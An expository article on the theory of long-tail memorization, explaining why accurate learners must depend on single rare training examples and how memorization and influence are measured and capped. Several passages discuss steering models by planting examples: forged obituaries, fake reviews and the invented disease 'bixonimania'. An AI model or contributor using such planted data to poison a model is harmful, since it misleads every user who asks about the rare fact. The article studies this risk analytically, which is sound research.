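# Long-Tail Memorization and the Influence of Single Training Examples

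## Definitions and the argument in outline

Machine-learning models learn from training data, which contain very little about many of the questions people ask. Researchers call these rare cases the long tail. They say a model has memorized a training example when its answer depends on that example rather than on a pattern across many. Theoretical work begun by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman in 2019 shows that a model must memorize some of its rare examples to be as accurate as its data allow, which means that whoever supplied those examples determines some of the model's answers.

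Einstein's birthday appears in many places in the training data, and large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) seldom get it wrong. A retired schoolteacher's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays like this to illustrate facts that appear once in the data. If a model gets the schoolteacher's birthday right, it does so because of that one page, since nothing else in the data bears on the date. If the newspaper misprinted the date, or someone deliberately changed it, a model that learned the page will repeat the wrong date just as readily.

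Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in a few blog posts and preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed). Chatbots then began to suggest it to people who described the symptoms, though only after ruling out more common conditions such as allergies, as she recounts in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The chatbots may not have learned of it from training data, because they also read the live web. The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is clearer evidence of the effect of training. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces it to a glitch in the data. Models older than GPT-3 do not produce the phrase, according to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron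 microscopy” is real*, and it probably got into GPT-3 through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

### The long tail

The long tail consists of the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a large share of the data. The usual mathematical model is Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i, so the tenth most common kind is a tenth as common as the first. With 50,000 kinds, the most common accounts for about 9% of all cases. The 49,000 kinds below the top thousand each account for less than one case in 11,000, but together they make up about a third of the total.

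In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) uses "subpopulation" to mean a group of similar cases that a learner tends to answer alike. Photos of birds, for example, fall into groups by species and by viewpoint, such as close-ups and birds against the sky. The groups depend on how the learner represents its data, so they need not match any category a person would name. For a language model, questions about one obscure person might form a subpopulation.

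A singleton is the only training example from its subpopulation. Feldman calculates that if one draws 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations under Zipf's law, about 17% of the examples will be singletons. By an estimate due to Alan Turing, this share is also roughly the chance that the next example drawn will come from a subpopulation not in the sample.

### Memorization and influence

Label memorization measures how much more likely a model is to give an example's label when that example was in its training data. Suppose example i in a training set S consists of an input xᵢ (a photo, a question) and a label yᵢ (the species, the answer). Training involves chance, so one compares probabilities over many training runs. Writing h for the trained model, Feldman's definition is:

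mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when h trains on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when h trains on S without example i]

Suppose models trained with a certain photo of a rare heron name its species correctly 90% of the time, and models trained without it do so 15% of the time. The photo's memorization score is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. A photo of a sparrow would score near zero, because models can learn that label from thousands of other sparrow photos. A high score means that the label the model gives a photo depends on having trained on that photo. It does not mean that the model has stored the picture.

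People rarely ask a model about its own training examples, though. What they notice is the effect on other queries, and for this Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use the same subtraction with a different query (x, y) in place of the example:

infl(i, x, y) = Pr[h(x) = y when h trains on S] − Pr[h(x) = y when h trains on S without example i]

If the heron photo raises accuracy on another photo of the same species from 20% to 70%, its influence on that photo is 0.5. Memorization is the special case in which the query is the example itself. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, call memorization self-influence and influence on other examples cross-influence. The two can differ, since a model may memorize a mislabelled photo completely without getting any better at anything else.

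Averaging over test examples can hide this kind of influence. If training on the heron photo raises the probability of a correct classification by 0.5 on one test photo out of 50,000 and changes nothing on the others, its average influence is only 0.00001, even though it decides whether the model gets that one photo right in half of all training runs. Similarly, an obituary can almost entirely determine a model's answer to a question about one schoolteacher while having almost no influence on average across everything people ask.

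Feldman and Zhang searched ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, for pairs of one training image and one test image of the same class in which the training image had a memorization of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They found 1,641 pairs covering 1,462 test images, about 3% of the test set. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image met both thresholds. These figures are estimates from 2,000 models, each trained on a random 70% of the data, because removing images one at a time would take too many training runs. Almost all influences above 0.4 linked near-duplicates or images from the same set of photos, so the largest effects are partly due to how people assembled the collection. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and there the paired images looked alike but mostly did not come from the same set of photos.

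### Examples and contributors

Influence is a property of a training example, but the worry about steering concerns the people who supply examples. Steering means causing a model to give the answers one wants by choosing what one contributes. A contributor is a person or organisation that supplies training examples, whether one or thousands. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* credits the invented disease, bixonimania, to Osmanovic Thunström and her team, so several texts can be traced to a single contributor.

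The difference matters because measuring the influence of one example at a time can miss the effect of repetition. If someone posts the same false claim on four pages, deleting any one of them from the training data leaves three, and the model's answer may hardly change. Each page then has near-zero influence, even though the four together determine the answer. A small influence per example therefore doesn't prove that each contributor has little influence.

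### Guarantees that cap influence

A memorization-limited learner is a learning method for which no example's label memorization exceeds a fixed cap. Uniform stability asks for more, since it covers every query and not just the example itself. Dagan and Feldman (2019), in *PAC learning with stable and private predictions*, state it as follows. For any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example, any query x and any answer y,

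Pr[the model trained on S answers y to x] ≤ Pr[the model trained on S′ answers y to x] + γ

where γ is the cap. Differential privacy limits the ratio instead of the difference:

Pr[the model trained on S answers y to x] ≤ e^ε × Pr[the model trained on S′ answers y to x]

A smaller epsilon (ε) means a stronger guarantee, and some versions add a small allowance δ to the right side of the formula. The original form of differential privacy protects the whole trained model, including its parameters. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) introduced the weaker version used here, which protects one answer at a time.

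The two caps have very different effects on rare facts. Suppose a model trained without the obituary guesses evenly among 365 dates, so it is right 0.27% of the time. With γ = 0.1, adding the obituary in place of some other page can raise this to about 10%. With ε = 1, where e^ε is about 2.7, it can raise it only to about 0.7%. Under either cap, the model will still get the birthday wrong at least about 90% of the time, a small example of how such caps reduce accuracy.

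Both guarantees weaken as one party controls more examples. Changing k examples can shift a probability by up to kγ, or by a factor of up to e^(kε), so γ = 0.1 places no limit on a contributor with ten pages. The strength of a guarantee therefore depends on what it counts as one unit of data. The blog *Ted is writing things* lists Apple features that collect usage statistics under differential privacy. Apple's documented unit is a single collection event, and a device may send several a day. Ted converts the guarantees to cover a user's whole day. The resulting epsilons include 2 for a feature on health data, which allows a factor of about 7, and 16 for one on autoplaying videos, which allows a factor of nearly 9 million and is almost no guarantee on its own.

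Privacy is the usual reason for wanting such caps, but there are two others when many people share a model. The first is that a cap lowers the reward for misreporting. Suppose a hotel owner would gain 1,000 euros if a model recommended the hotel to a certain customer. If γ is 0.01, one false review adds at most 10 euros to the owner's expected gain from that query, and may not be worth the trouble. The second is that a cap limits the power of any single contributor. An error in a widely used model reaches everyone who asks, not just the readers of one newspaper, and few people would want one party to have that reach because it happened to write the page. Dagan and Feldman note that stability gives some protection against targeted poisoning, in which an attacker adds training examples to change the answer to a chosen query. However, the cap applies just as strictly to the honest author of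 the only page on a subject.

### The argument in six steps

Feldman's theory supplies the first four steps. The last two apply it to contributors who choose their examples on purpose.

1. Rare cases carry much of the weight. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe web-scale training text as following steep power laws, with most knowledge appearing infrequently. In the Zipf example above, about 8% of queries would fall on subpopulations with exactly one training example. Rare facts also increasingly separate good models from each other, since leading models now tend to agree on common factual questions, as *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) points out.

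2. The answers to rare cases cannot be inferred from the rest of the data. This is true of some facts and false of others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) takes up a distinction between arbitrary facts, which a model must learn from observations, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. A million other birthdays are no help with the schoolteacher's, whereas a model that has learned to add can handle a sum that nobody has ever written down. Kalai and colleagues reckon that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the data, a model fresh from its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, by Turing's reasoning about what the sample misses. Many rare cases presumably lie somewhere in between, as a model that knows other herons can say something sensible about a rare one.

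3. The learner cannot tell rare examples worth learning from worthless ones. Out of n training examples, a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of all cases will typically supply one, and people will ask about it again. A freak case from a far rarer subpopulation also supplies one example if it supplies any, and then hardly ever comes up again. Feldman's point is that a single sample looks the same either way. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that current frameworks lump valid but unusual examples together with noise, and they want training methods that separate the two. That may well work for blurred or garbled photos. It is hard to see how it would work for a birthday, where 4 May looks no noisier than 5 May.

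4. So an accurate learner lets single examples decide. If the label on a singleton is more likely to be right than any other label, the best bet is to go with it, and Feldman proved that in a simple model of long-tailed data every singleton that a learner fails to fit costs it accuracy on average.

5. The learner cannot tell honest rare examples from planted ones. A forged obituary can match a real one in everything but the date. This looks like the most contestable of the premises, because web pages come with authors, hosts and histories that a developer could check. Bixonimania does little to settle it. The planted papers included a statement that the whole paper was made up, and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. That nothing filtered them out is evidence of careless filtering, and says little about what a careful filter could catch.

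6. So a few contributors can steer the learner on rare cases. The restriction to rare cases is essential, since a forged page about Einstein's birthday has to compete with all the correct ones.

Steps 4 and 6 assume that the learner must answer. If it could reply "I don't know" whenever it had only one source, a forged obituary would have no effect. Developers have had little reason to build models that way. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave at most partial credit. Most obituaries presumably give the correct date, and such a model would withhold those dates too.

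## Why accuracy on rare cases requires memorizing single examples

Feldman's explanation for why the most accurate models memorize is that a learner loses accuracy on long-tailed data when it leaves rare examples unlearned, by a calculable amount. Neural networks, the most accurate models available, typically get 95–100% of their training examples right and often only 50–80% of new ones, as Feldman notes, so they must have memorized many labels. Their accuracy conflicts with the traditional view that memorization is a fault because a learner that fits every odd example also learns the errors in the data and does worse on new cases. Other theorists had shown that fitting everything can be harmless, but Feldman and Zhang point out that some methods that don't fit everything do equally well under the same conditions, so harmlessness can't explain why the best methods memorize.

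### The model

In the simplest version, the world consists of N separate points, each with one correct label. The schoolteacher's birthday is one point and Einstein's is another. The points have no structure, so no point resembles another. The learner receives n random points with their labels and must label new points drawn from the same distribution.

Feldman assigns each point a frequency picked at random from a list, such as the one that Zipf's law produces, and then rescales the frequencies to add up to 1, which changes little. The learner may therefore know that a few points are very common and thousands are very rare, but not which are which. It has to infer how common each point is from how often the point appears in the sample.

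Labels come from a probability distribution over all possible labellings of the points, which represents what the learner knows in advance about how the labels are related. The main theorem holds whether the labels are independent coin flips, in which case knowing some doesn't help predict the others, or follow a simple rule that the learner can infer from a few examples.

A learner's score is its error rate averaged over all these random choices. The benchmark is opt, the lowest average error that any learner could achieve with n examples. This benchmark is usually well above zero because some points never appear in the sample.

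### What it costs not to fit an example

A learner fits an example if the trained model gives that example's label. Feldman's main theorem (Theorem 2.3) is:

average error ≥ opt + the sum over ℓ of τ_ℓ × (number of points that appear ℓ times in the sample and that the learner does not fit)

where

τ_ℓ = E[α^(ℓ+1) (1 − α)^(n−ℓ)] / E[α^ℓ (1 − α)^(n−ℓ)]

Here α is the frequency of a single point, and E is the average over the frequencies the point might have. τ_ℓ is the expected frequency of a point that appeared ℓ times among n examples. For example, if points that appeared once each make up one query in 100,000 on average, then getting one of them wrong adds an average of one error per 100,000 queries.

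To prove this, Feldman fixes the sample and writes the error as a sum over all points. Each point contributes its expected frequency times the probability that the learner gets it wrong. Multiplying the two is valid because frequencies are independent of labels in the model.

The expected frequency then follows from Bayes' rule. A point with frequency α appears in ℓ given positions of the sample, and in no others, with probability α^ℓ (1 − α)^(n−ℓ). The probability of the rest of the sample doesn't depend on α. Bayes' rule therefore weights each possible frequency by its prior probability times α^ℓ (1 − α)^(n−ℓ), and the weighted average is τ_ℓ.

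A learner has seen the correct label of every point in the sample, so the lowest possible error on those points is zero, and each one it fails to fit adds τ_ℓ. For a point outside the sample, no learner can do better than to pick the most likely label given everything it has seen. The best learner fits every sample point and picks the most likely label everywhere else, and its error is opt. Any other learner's error exceeds opt by at least τ_ℓ for each sample point it doesn't fit, because it can't do better than the best learner on points outside the sample.

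The best learner fits everything it has seen without using the list of frequencies. The list only determines how much accuracy a learner would lose by not fitting everything.

### A worked example with Zipf's law

In the earlier case of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 points under Zipf's law, about 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are singletons. Feldman calculates that τ₁ is about 0.47/n, so a singleton makes up roughly one query in 106,000 on average. This is less than its 1/n share of the sample because many points are very rare, and some of them get into the sample by luck. It is still about five times the frequency of the rarest point, 0.09/n.

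Together, the singletons account for 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8%, of queries. Suppose there are ten equally likely labels and the labels of other points are no help. A learner that ignores the singletons has to guess, and gets nine tenths of these queries wrong:

0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9 ≈ 0.07

That is 7 percentage points of extra error, on top of the optimal error of about 15%. The optimal error is that high because about 17% of queries are points that never appeared in the sample, and even the best learner gets nine tenths of those wrong. Ignoring the singletons therefore lowers accuracy from about 85% to a little over 77%. With two labels instead of ten, Feldman puts the extra error at 4 points and the optimal error at 8.5%, so in both cases the error rises by almost half.

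A learner also has to fit points that appear more than once. In this example, about 2,000 points appear exactly twice. The formula gives each an expected frequency of about 1.1/n, so together they make up more than 4% of queries. Memorization scores don't measure the learner's dependence on these points, because deleting one copy leaves the other in place.

### Why worthless examples have to be learned too

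The key step is easy to see with a simpler list of frequencies, in which Feldman puts half the total weight on points with frequency 1/n and half on points with frequency 1/n². For n = 1,000, these frequencies are 1/1,000 and 1/1,000,000.

| | Points with frequency 1 in 1,000 | Points with frequency 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of points | 500 | 500,000 |
| Share of all queries | 50% | 50% |
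| Points that appear exactly once in the sample | about 184 | about 500 |
| Share of queries that fall on those singletons | 18.4% | 0.05% |

The 184 singletons in the middle column are well worth learning, but the 500 in the last column are almost useless because those points will almost never come up again. In the sample they all look the same, since each is one point with one label. The learner can work out that about 27% of its singletons are useful, but it can't tell which. If there are two equally likely labels, ignoring all the singletons lowers accuracy by about 9 percentage points. Memorizing a useless one does no harm in this model, so the best policy is to memorize all 684.

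Older theory implied that learners should not memorize singletons, because many standard guarantees about a learner's error make no assumption about the frequencies. These guarantees have to hold even if memorizing singletons brings no benefit, so a learner that used one to choose how much to memorize would memorize no singletons.

Real developers do know something about frequencies. They can look at what people ask and guess that a mayor will attract more questions than a private citizen. Feldman grants that a learner that knew the true frequencies could skip the rare half of the points and still come within 1/n of the optimum. In the example, such a learner would memorize 184 labels instead of 684, but it would depend just as much on those 184. A learner must memorize the worthless singletons because it can't tell them from the useful ones, but it would have to memorize the useful ones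 anyway. A contributor would want to control those useful examples because people ask about them.

A shakier assumption is that people ask about each point as often as it appears in the training data. People probably ask about their own dentist more often than the web would suggest, and many web pages cover things nobody asks about. In that case, missing a singleton adds to the expected error by the average rate at which people ask about a singleton, which could be higher or lower than 0.47/n. The argument still holds unless that rate is negligible.

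### When the cost vanishes

Memorizing single examples from a long-tailed distribution improves accuracy only if substantial weight falls on points with frequencies near 1/n. These points are rare enough to appear only once in the training data but common enough to come up again. Feldman proves that τ₁ is at least 1/(5n) times the share of the weight that lies between frequencies 1/(3n) and 2/n, and that τ₁ becomes negligible if there is a wide enough gap in the frequencies around 1/n.

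Suppose a sample of 50,000 comes from a distribution with half its weight on common points, each of which appears at least 30 times on average. The other half is spread over billions of very rare points, each with a frequency below one in 5 billion. About 25,000 examples will then appear only once in the sample, but a learner that ignores all of them will lose at most 0.002 percentage points of accuracy. Nobody would expect real data to have such a gap between common and rare frequencies. Under Zipf's law, for example, frequencies fall smoothly from the most common to the rarest.

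Real data sets differ, however, in how thinly they cover rare cases, and Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked at how this affects the value of memorizing. They gave every training image a random extra label and added a small component to the network that tried to predict it. The component can succeed only if the network's internal representation holds details specific to each image, so they penalized the network whenever the component succeeded. On the full ImageNet collection, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, a different image collection, even a mild penalty lowered test accuracy. On subsets of ImageNet, the penalty helped only if the subset was large. On a version of ImageNet with few images for many of its classes, the penalty left the network unable to predict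 the rare classes at all.

This is roughly what one would expect if memorization helps where data are scarce. But the gain on full ImageNet is not good evidence that a network does better without memorizing. Becker and colleagues found that a penalty on the last of the network's twelve layers moved memorization into earlier layers instead of removing it. When they penalized all twelve, memorization fell throughout the network, but test accuracy did not improve.

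### Labels that other examples can predict

The main theorem is about fitting, and a learner can fit an example without memorizing it if the other examples are enough to predict its label. Models trained on the rare heron's photo name it correctly 90% of the time. If models trained without the photo did equally well, there would be nothing to memorize. But when a learner can't predict singletons from the other examples, a cap on memorization makes it get many of them wrong, and τ₁ gives the resulting loss in accuracy per example.

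Whether accuracy on rare cases requires memorization therefore depends on how predictable their labels are. *Memorize to Generalize* (Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi, 2022) states the assumption behind Feldman's result, which is that an example from one subpopulation gives little or no information about the labels of the others. This is surely true of birthdays. Kalai and colleagues prove a related result for language models whose probabilities roughly match the data, as they tend to after the first stage of training. The rate at which such a model generates errors is at least about twice its error rate when it is used to sort valid statements from random errors. Unpredictable facts thus cause errors in models that write text as well as in models that assign labels.

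Most rare cases are less arbitrary than birthdays. Suppose that in the Zipf example the rest of the data lets the learner predict 70% of the labels it hasn't seen. Ignoring the singletons then adds 2.4 percentage points to the error instead of 7. But the optimal error also falls, from about 15% to about 5%, because the learner does better on points that never appeared. Structure in the data therefore makes memorization matter less in absolute terms, but ignoring the singletons still raises the error by almost half, about the same proportion as before.

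Predictability also depends on the learner. Feldman notes that if a label follows a rule no practical program can find, the label is effectively random to such a program. The number of singletons depends on the learner too. A crude image classifier might put herons in flight, herons in reeds and herons at dusk in separate groups of one photo each, while a better one would group all three photos together, leaving no singletons. So the 17% in the Zipf example would fall as image classifiers improved, but better grouping would not help a learner predict the schoolteacher's birthday.

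### Labels that may be wrong

So far every label has been correct. Feldman extends the result to noisy data with a second theorem (2.4), in which a margin reduces the cost of ignoring each singleton. The margin is the probability that the observed label is right minus the probability of the likeliest alternative, or zero if some alternative is more likely:

average error ≥ opt + τ₁ × the sum over singletons of (margin × chance that the model does not give the observed label)

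Suppose someone picks a random 20% of the labels in the ten-label example and replaces them with labels chosen at random. Each label then has an 82% chance of being right, since some replacements will be correct by luck, and each alternative has a 2% chance, so the margin is 0.8. The accuracy lost by ignoring the singletons falls from 7.2 to 5.8 points. The best learner still memorizes every singleton, including the mislabeled ones. This applies only to singletons. If one sparrow photo among thousands has the wrong label, the learner can infer the right label from the other photos, and memorizing the wrong one may do harm.

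The theorem implies that the most accurate learner should follow a label, even a planted one, whenever that label is more likely to be correct than any other. Suppose that only 30% of the birthdays with a single source were correct, and that the wrong ones were spread evenly over the year. The date on the page would have a 30% chance of being right, against about 0.2% for any other date, so a learner that has to name a date should repeat the one on the page. This would be the most accurate policy even if forgers had planted most of the obituaries on the web. If a question has only two possible answers, the learner should stop following a source once it is wrong more than half the time. A learner that knew forgers always wrote 1 April could also discount that date.

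### From single points to subpopulations

A model will rarely meet exactly the same photo or wording twice. This is a problem for the theory, because fitting the training data has no value in itself when the training examples never come up again. Feldman observes that one could alter a model to give wrong answers on only its training photos, and its accuracy on new photos would hardly change.

Fitting a training example is valuable because the model's answer on it tends to carry over to similar cases. Feldman calls this coupling. A learner has coupling λ_ℓ if, for every subpopulation with ℓ training examples, the probabilities of its answers on one of those examples are within 1 − λ_ℓ of the probabilities of its answers on a random member of the subpopulation, measured in total variation distance (the largest gap in the probability of any set of answers). When λ₁ = 1, the model's answer on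 a random member follows the same probabilities as its answer on the single training example. Theorem 3.2 extends the main theorem to coupled learners by multiplying each τ_ℓ by λ_ℓ. If λ₁ were 0.6 in the ten-label Zipf example, ignoring the singletons would add 4.3 points of error instead of 7.2.

A language model that could complete the obituary word for word but couldn't answer a question about the schoolteacher's birthday would have fitted the example with almost no coupling. Training on the page would not help it answer such questions, and a forger could not change its answers by altering the page. Coupling makes a rare example useful, but it also lets someone steer the model by changing that example, and it is hard to see how a learner could have one effect without the other.

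How strong the coupling is in practice is partly an empirical question. It is complete for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training example, if every member of a subpopulation is more similar to the other members than to anything outside. For linear classifiers, Feldman proves strong coupling when different subpopulations point in nearly perpendicular directions. In an example with randomly placed clusters, the proof needs on the order of n² dimensions for n training examples, or billions for 50,000 examples, though coupling may well hold with far fewer dimensions. The argument for neural networks is only by analogy, since they behave somewhat like both of these methods. The best evidence that they have coupling comes from experiments on images, such as the pairs of training and test photos that Feldman and Zhang found in ImageNet.

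A single training example can also affect predictions outside its own subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies a linear model in which each example contains a few features and the correct answer is the sum of their contributions. Some features are common, and others appear in only one training example. Because most examples contain at most one rare feature, a learner that has learned the common features' contributions can infer a rare feature's contribution from a single example. It can then predict the answer for combinations of several rare features, even if no training example combined them. These predictions also carry over the noise in the original labels. If the noise in each label has variance σ², the expected squared error on a combination of t rare features can be as large as about tσ².

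Zhou and colleagues found something similar in neural networks that add up three handwritten digits. They added characters from another collection, each of which appeared exactly once in training. Networks that processed the three images separately and then combined the results could handle new sums with two of these characters. Networks did much worse if strong regularization kept them from memorizing, or if they took in all three images as one. By the same logic, a model that has learned a false birthday for the schoolteacher may also be wrong about her star sign and about who is the eldest in her family. Feldman's theorem leaves out these effects on other answers, so it may understate both the value of a single example and the damage a false one can do.

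### What "necessary" means

Feldman's abstract describes memorization as necessary for "close-to-optimal generalization error". In the Zipf example, a learner that memorizes no singletons is still right more than 77% of the time, but it would have to memorize them to approach the lowest error that any learner could reach with the same 50,000 examples. That error is a fairer benchmark than zero error, since no learner could know the labels of points that never appeared. Feldman's result also assumes that the learner answers every query.

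The result holds for each sample separately, but it is still an average over the problems (the frequencies and labels) that could have produced that sample. On one particular problem, a learner may do well without memorizing anything. If a programmer knew the schoolteacher and wrote her birthday into the software, the model would get it right even with no obituary in the training data. The theorem rules out only a method that does well without memorizing across all the problems that looked equally likely beforehand. Feldman says the result extends easily to the worst case over labels, and left the worst case over frequencies for future work. For a general-purpose model, the average seems the right thing to look at, since nobody can write in the answers to millions of obscure questions in advance.

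Other definitions of memorization lead to different conclusions. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) considers stochastic convex optimization, where a learner looks for the lowest point of an average of bowl-shaped functions. It proves that any learner that memorizes its data, in a sense specific to that field, can be replaced by one that doesn't memorize and has comparable generalization error. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) cautions on similar grounds against reading the necessity of memorization too broadly. These results don't contradict Feldman's, because they concern a different setting and a different notion of memorization, but they do rule out the claim that all learning requires memorization. It remains true that a learner must rely on single examples where those examples hold information it can't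 get anywhere else.

### Results from other models

Cheng and colleagues reached a conclusion related to Feldman's for linear regression with more parameters than examples and no long tail. They prove that when the noise level σ² is small, the best predictions require a training error on the order of σ⁴, well below the noise level. With twice as many parameters as examples and σ² = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.0002, or a fiftieth of the noise level. Above a certain training error, the loss in accuracy grows at least in proportion to that error. This is good evidence that close fitting can be necessary for reasons other than rare subpopulations. It has less bearing on single examples, because Cheng and colleagues measure memorization by training error rather than by how much a prediction depends on one example.

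In *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures*, Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) built a model that keeps the rare subpopulations but replaces the unstructured points with positions in space. Their motivating example is film reviews, where most positive reviews are full of praise and most negative ones are full of complaints, but a few negative ones are full of sarcastic praise. In the model, positive reviews form a bell-shaped cluster around a point μ, and a proportion p of the negative reviews cluster around −μ. The remaining negative reviews, the sarcastic ones, cluster around 3μ, on the far side of the positive reviews.

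A linear classifier draws a single straight boundary, so it can't put both negative clusters on the same side without the positive one. Bolatov and colleagues prove that its error stays at or above roughly (1 − p)/2 however far apart the clusters are. With p = 0.9 that is 5%, equivalent to misclassifying every sarcastic review. Given enough data, the error of a classifier that allows for a third cluster approaches zero as the clusters move apart. When neighbouring centres are four standard deviations apart, the paper's formulas give an error of about 8% for the linear classifier and at most 3.4% for the other. In simulations with 7,000 training examples, the linear classifier's error agreed with its formula, and the other classifier's error was mostly below its bound.

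The mixture model is, however, a weaker test of Feldman's claim than it looks. About 350 of the 7,000 examples come from the rare cluster, far more than one. The classifier is also given p and the spread of the clusters, and a single estimate of μ, based on all the examples, determines all three centres. Deleting one sarcastic review would hardly move the boundary, so its memorization score would be close to zero. The model supports the claim that an accurate learner must treat rare groups separately, but it does not test whether such a learner must depend on any one example.

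## How much of an example must be stored, and how more data reduces it

Feldman's 2019 theorem concerns the label a model gives to a rare example. Other results concern how many bits of information about its training data a model must keep. A model might learn the one-word label of a heron photo while keeping little of the information in its millions of pixels. But in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) proved that on some tasks an accurate model must keep much of the whole example, including details irrelevant to the task.

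### Storing irrelevant details

Their measure is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Writing X for the training data, M for the trained model and P for the true distribution of the data, the measure is:

I(X; M | P) = H(X | P) − H(X | M, P)

Here H is the uncertainty about X, in bits. The formula measures how much the model could teach an observer about the training photos if the observer hadn't seen them but knew everything about herons in general. Facts about herons don't count, because the observer already knows them, but the reeds in the background of one photo do.

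In one of the tasks, each example is a list of d yes/no features and belongs to one of many clusters. Each cluster fixes the values of a small random set of features for all its members, and the other features are set by coin flips. The learner sees labelled examples and must name the cluster of a new one.

Suppose d = 10,000 and a cluster fixes 400 features. A learner with one example from the cluster can't identify those 400, so it has to count how many features a new case shares with that example. Another member of the cluster will share about 5,200: the 400 fixed features and half of the rest. An outsider will share about 5,000, give or take 50, so the two are easy to tell apart. If the model had kept only 1,000 features, the counts would be about 520 and 500, give or take 16, and the model would often be wrong. An accurate model therefore has to keep most of the example, although 9,600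 of its 10,000 features are irrelevant.

Brown and colleagues prove that if a learner's error is within a small constant of the lowest possible, I(X; M | P) is at least a constant fraction of nd, the size of the whole data set. This holds for every learning algorithm and every type of model. The simplest version has as many equally common clusters as examples, so about 37% of the examples are singletons. The proof relies on these singletons. A learner that already knew the fixed features would need far less storage. For 1,000 clusters with 1% extra error allowed, their formula says it would need around 220 bits per cluster, ignoring constants.

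The other task is a simplified version of predicting text. Each subpopulation has a hidden string of bits, and each training example is a copy of the beginning of that string with some errors. The learner must predict the next bit of another partial copy. An almost optimal model has to store nearly everything in its singletons, including the errors, because a question could be about any part of the string and a single copy doesn't show which bits are wrong. If 5% of the bits are wrong, the pattern of errors alone amounts to about 0.29 bits of information per bit of text. Similarly, people might ask about the birthday, school or husband of the schoolteacher in an obituary, and a model with no other source has no way to identify which details the newspaper got wrong.

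For the cluster task, Brown and colleagues conjecture that the model must store its singletons almost completely, but their proof method can't establish more than about 72% of the bits. Their theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can extract the stored information efficiently. They tested extraction on logistic regression models (simple linear classifiers) and neural networks trained on artificial data from this task. Using only queries, they searched for inputs that a model confidently assigned to a given cluster, and recovered over 97% of the singletons' bits on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

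The proofs assume that clusters are independent, which is a big simplification for language or images. Brown and colleagues believe that weaker results would hold without this assumption, as long as each example mixes useful and irrelevant details and the learner can't tell which is which.

### From one example to many

Because this bound relies on singletons, it gives little information about a species with two photos, or ten. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, extended the analysis to any number of examples. In their basic task, a learner sees n members of one cluster and must then tell new members from outsiders. They define excess memorization as the information a model has about its training data beyond what it has about the cluster:

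excess memorization = I(model; training data) − I(model; cluster)

This is the same quantity that Brown and colleagues used, with the cluster in the role of P. The lower bound comes from strong data processing inequalities. The ordinary data processing inequality states that processing data can't create information. A model learns about a new case only through its training data, so it can't have more information about the new case than about the training data. The strong version adds that if the new case resembles the training data only weakly, the model's information about the new case is at most a small fraction ρ of its information about the training data. The proof then takes four steps:

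1. To have an error rate of at most α, a model needs at least (1 − 2α) log₂((1 − α)/α) bits of information about a new member of the cluster. For α = 1/3, this is a third of a bit.
2. By the strong inequality, the model must have at least 1/ρ times as much information about its training data.
3. Some of that information is about the cluster itself, and so is relevant. A second strong inequality limits this part to a fraction τ.
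4. The excess is therefore at least (1 − τ)/ρ times the amount in step 1.

In the Gaussian version of the task, the members of a cluster scatter around a random centre in a bell-shaped cloud with d dimensions. Each feature of a member has correlation λ with the centre and λ² with the same feature of another member. For n examples, Feldman and colleagues calculate:

ρ = λ⁴n / (1 + λ²(n − 1)) and τ = λ²n / (1 + λ²(n − 1))

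so that

(1 − τ)/ρ = (1 − λ²) / (λ⁴n)

They set λ to a constant times d^(−1/4), just strong enough for a learner to succeed with a single example. The bound is then on the order of d/n. If the constant is 1 and d = 10,000, then λ = 0.1, and ρ is 0.0001 with one example, so each bit of information about a new case requires 10,000 bits about the training example.

In the sparse Boolean case, a yes/no task with a few fixed features, the requirement is on the order of d/2^(2n), so each additional example divides it by four. The table compares the two rates for d = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

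| Examples from the cluster | Gaussian case, d/n | Sparse Boolean case, d/2^(2n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 bits | 2,500 bits |
| 2 | 5,000 bits | 625 bits |
| 10 | 1,000 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 100 | 100 bits | practically 0 |

The difference in the first row only reflects the constants, but the difference further down is real and comes from how quickly a learner can discover which details are irrelevant. In the sparse Boolean case, a learner can rule out a feature once two members of the cluster disagree on it. With ten examples from the cluster with 400 fixed features, only about 19 of the 9,600 irrelevant features will match in all ten by chance, so the learner can discard the other irrelevant features.

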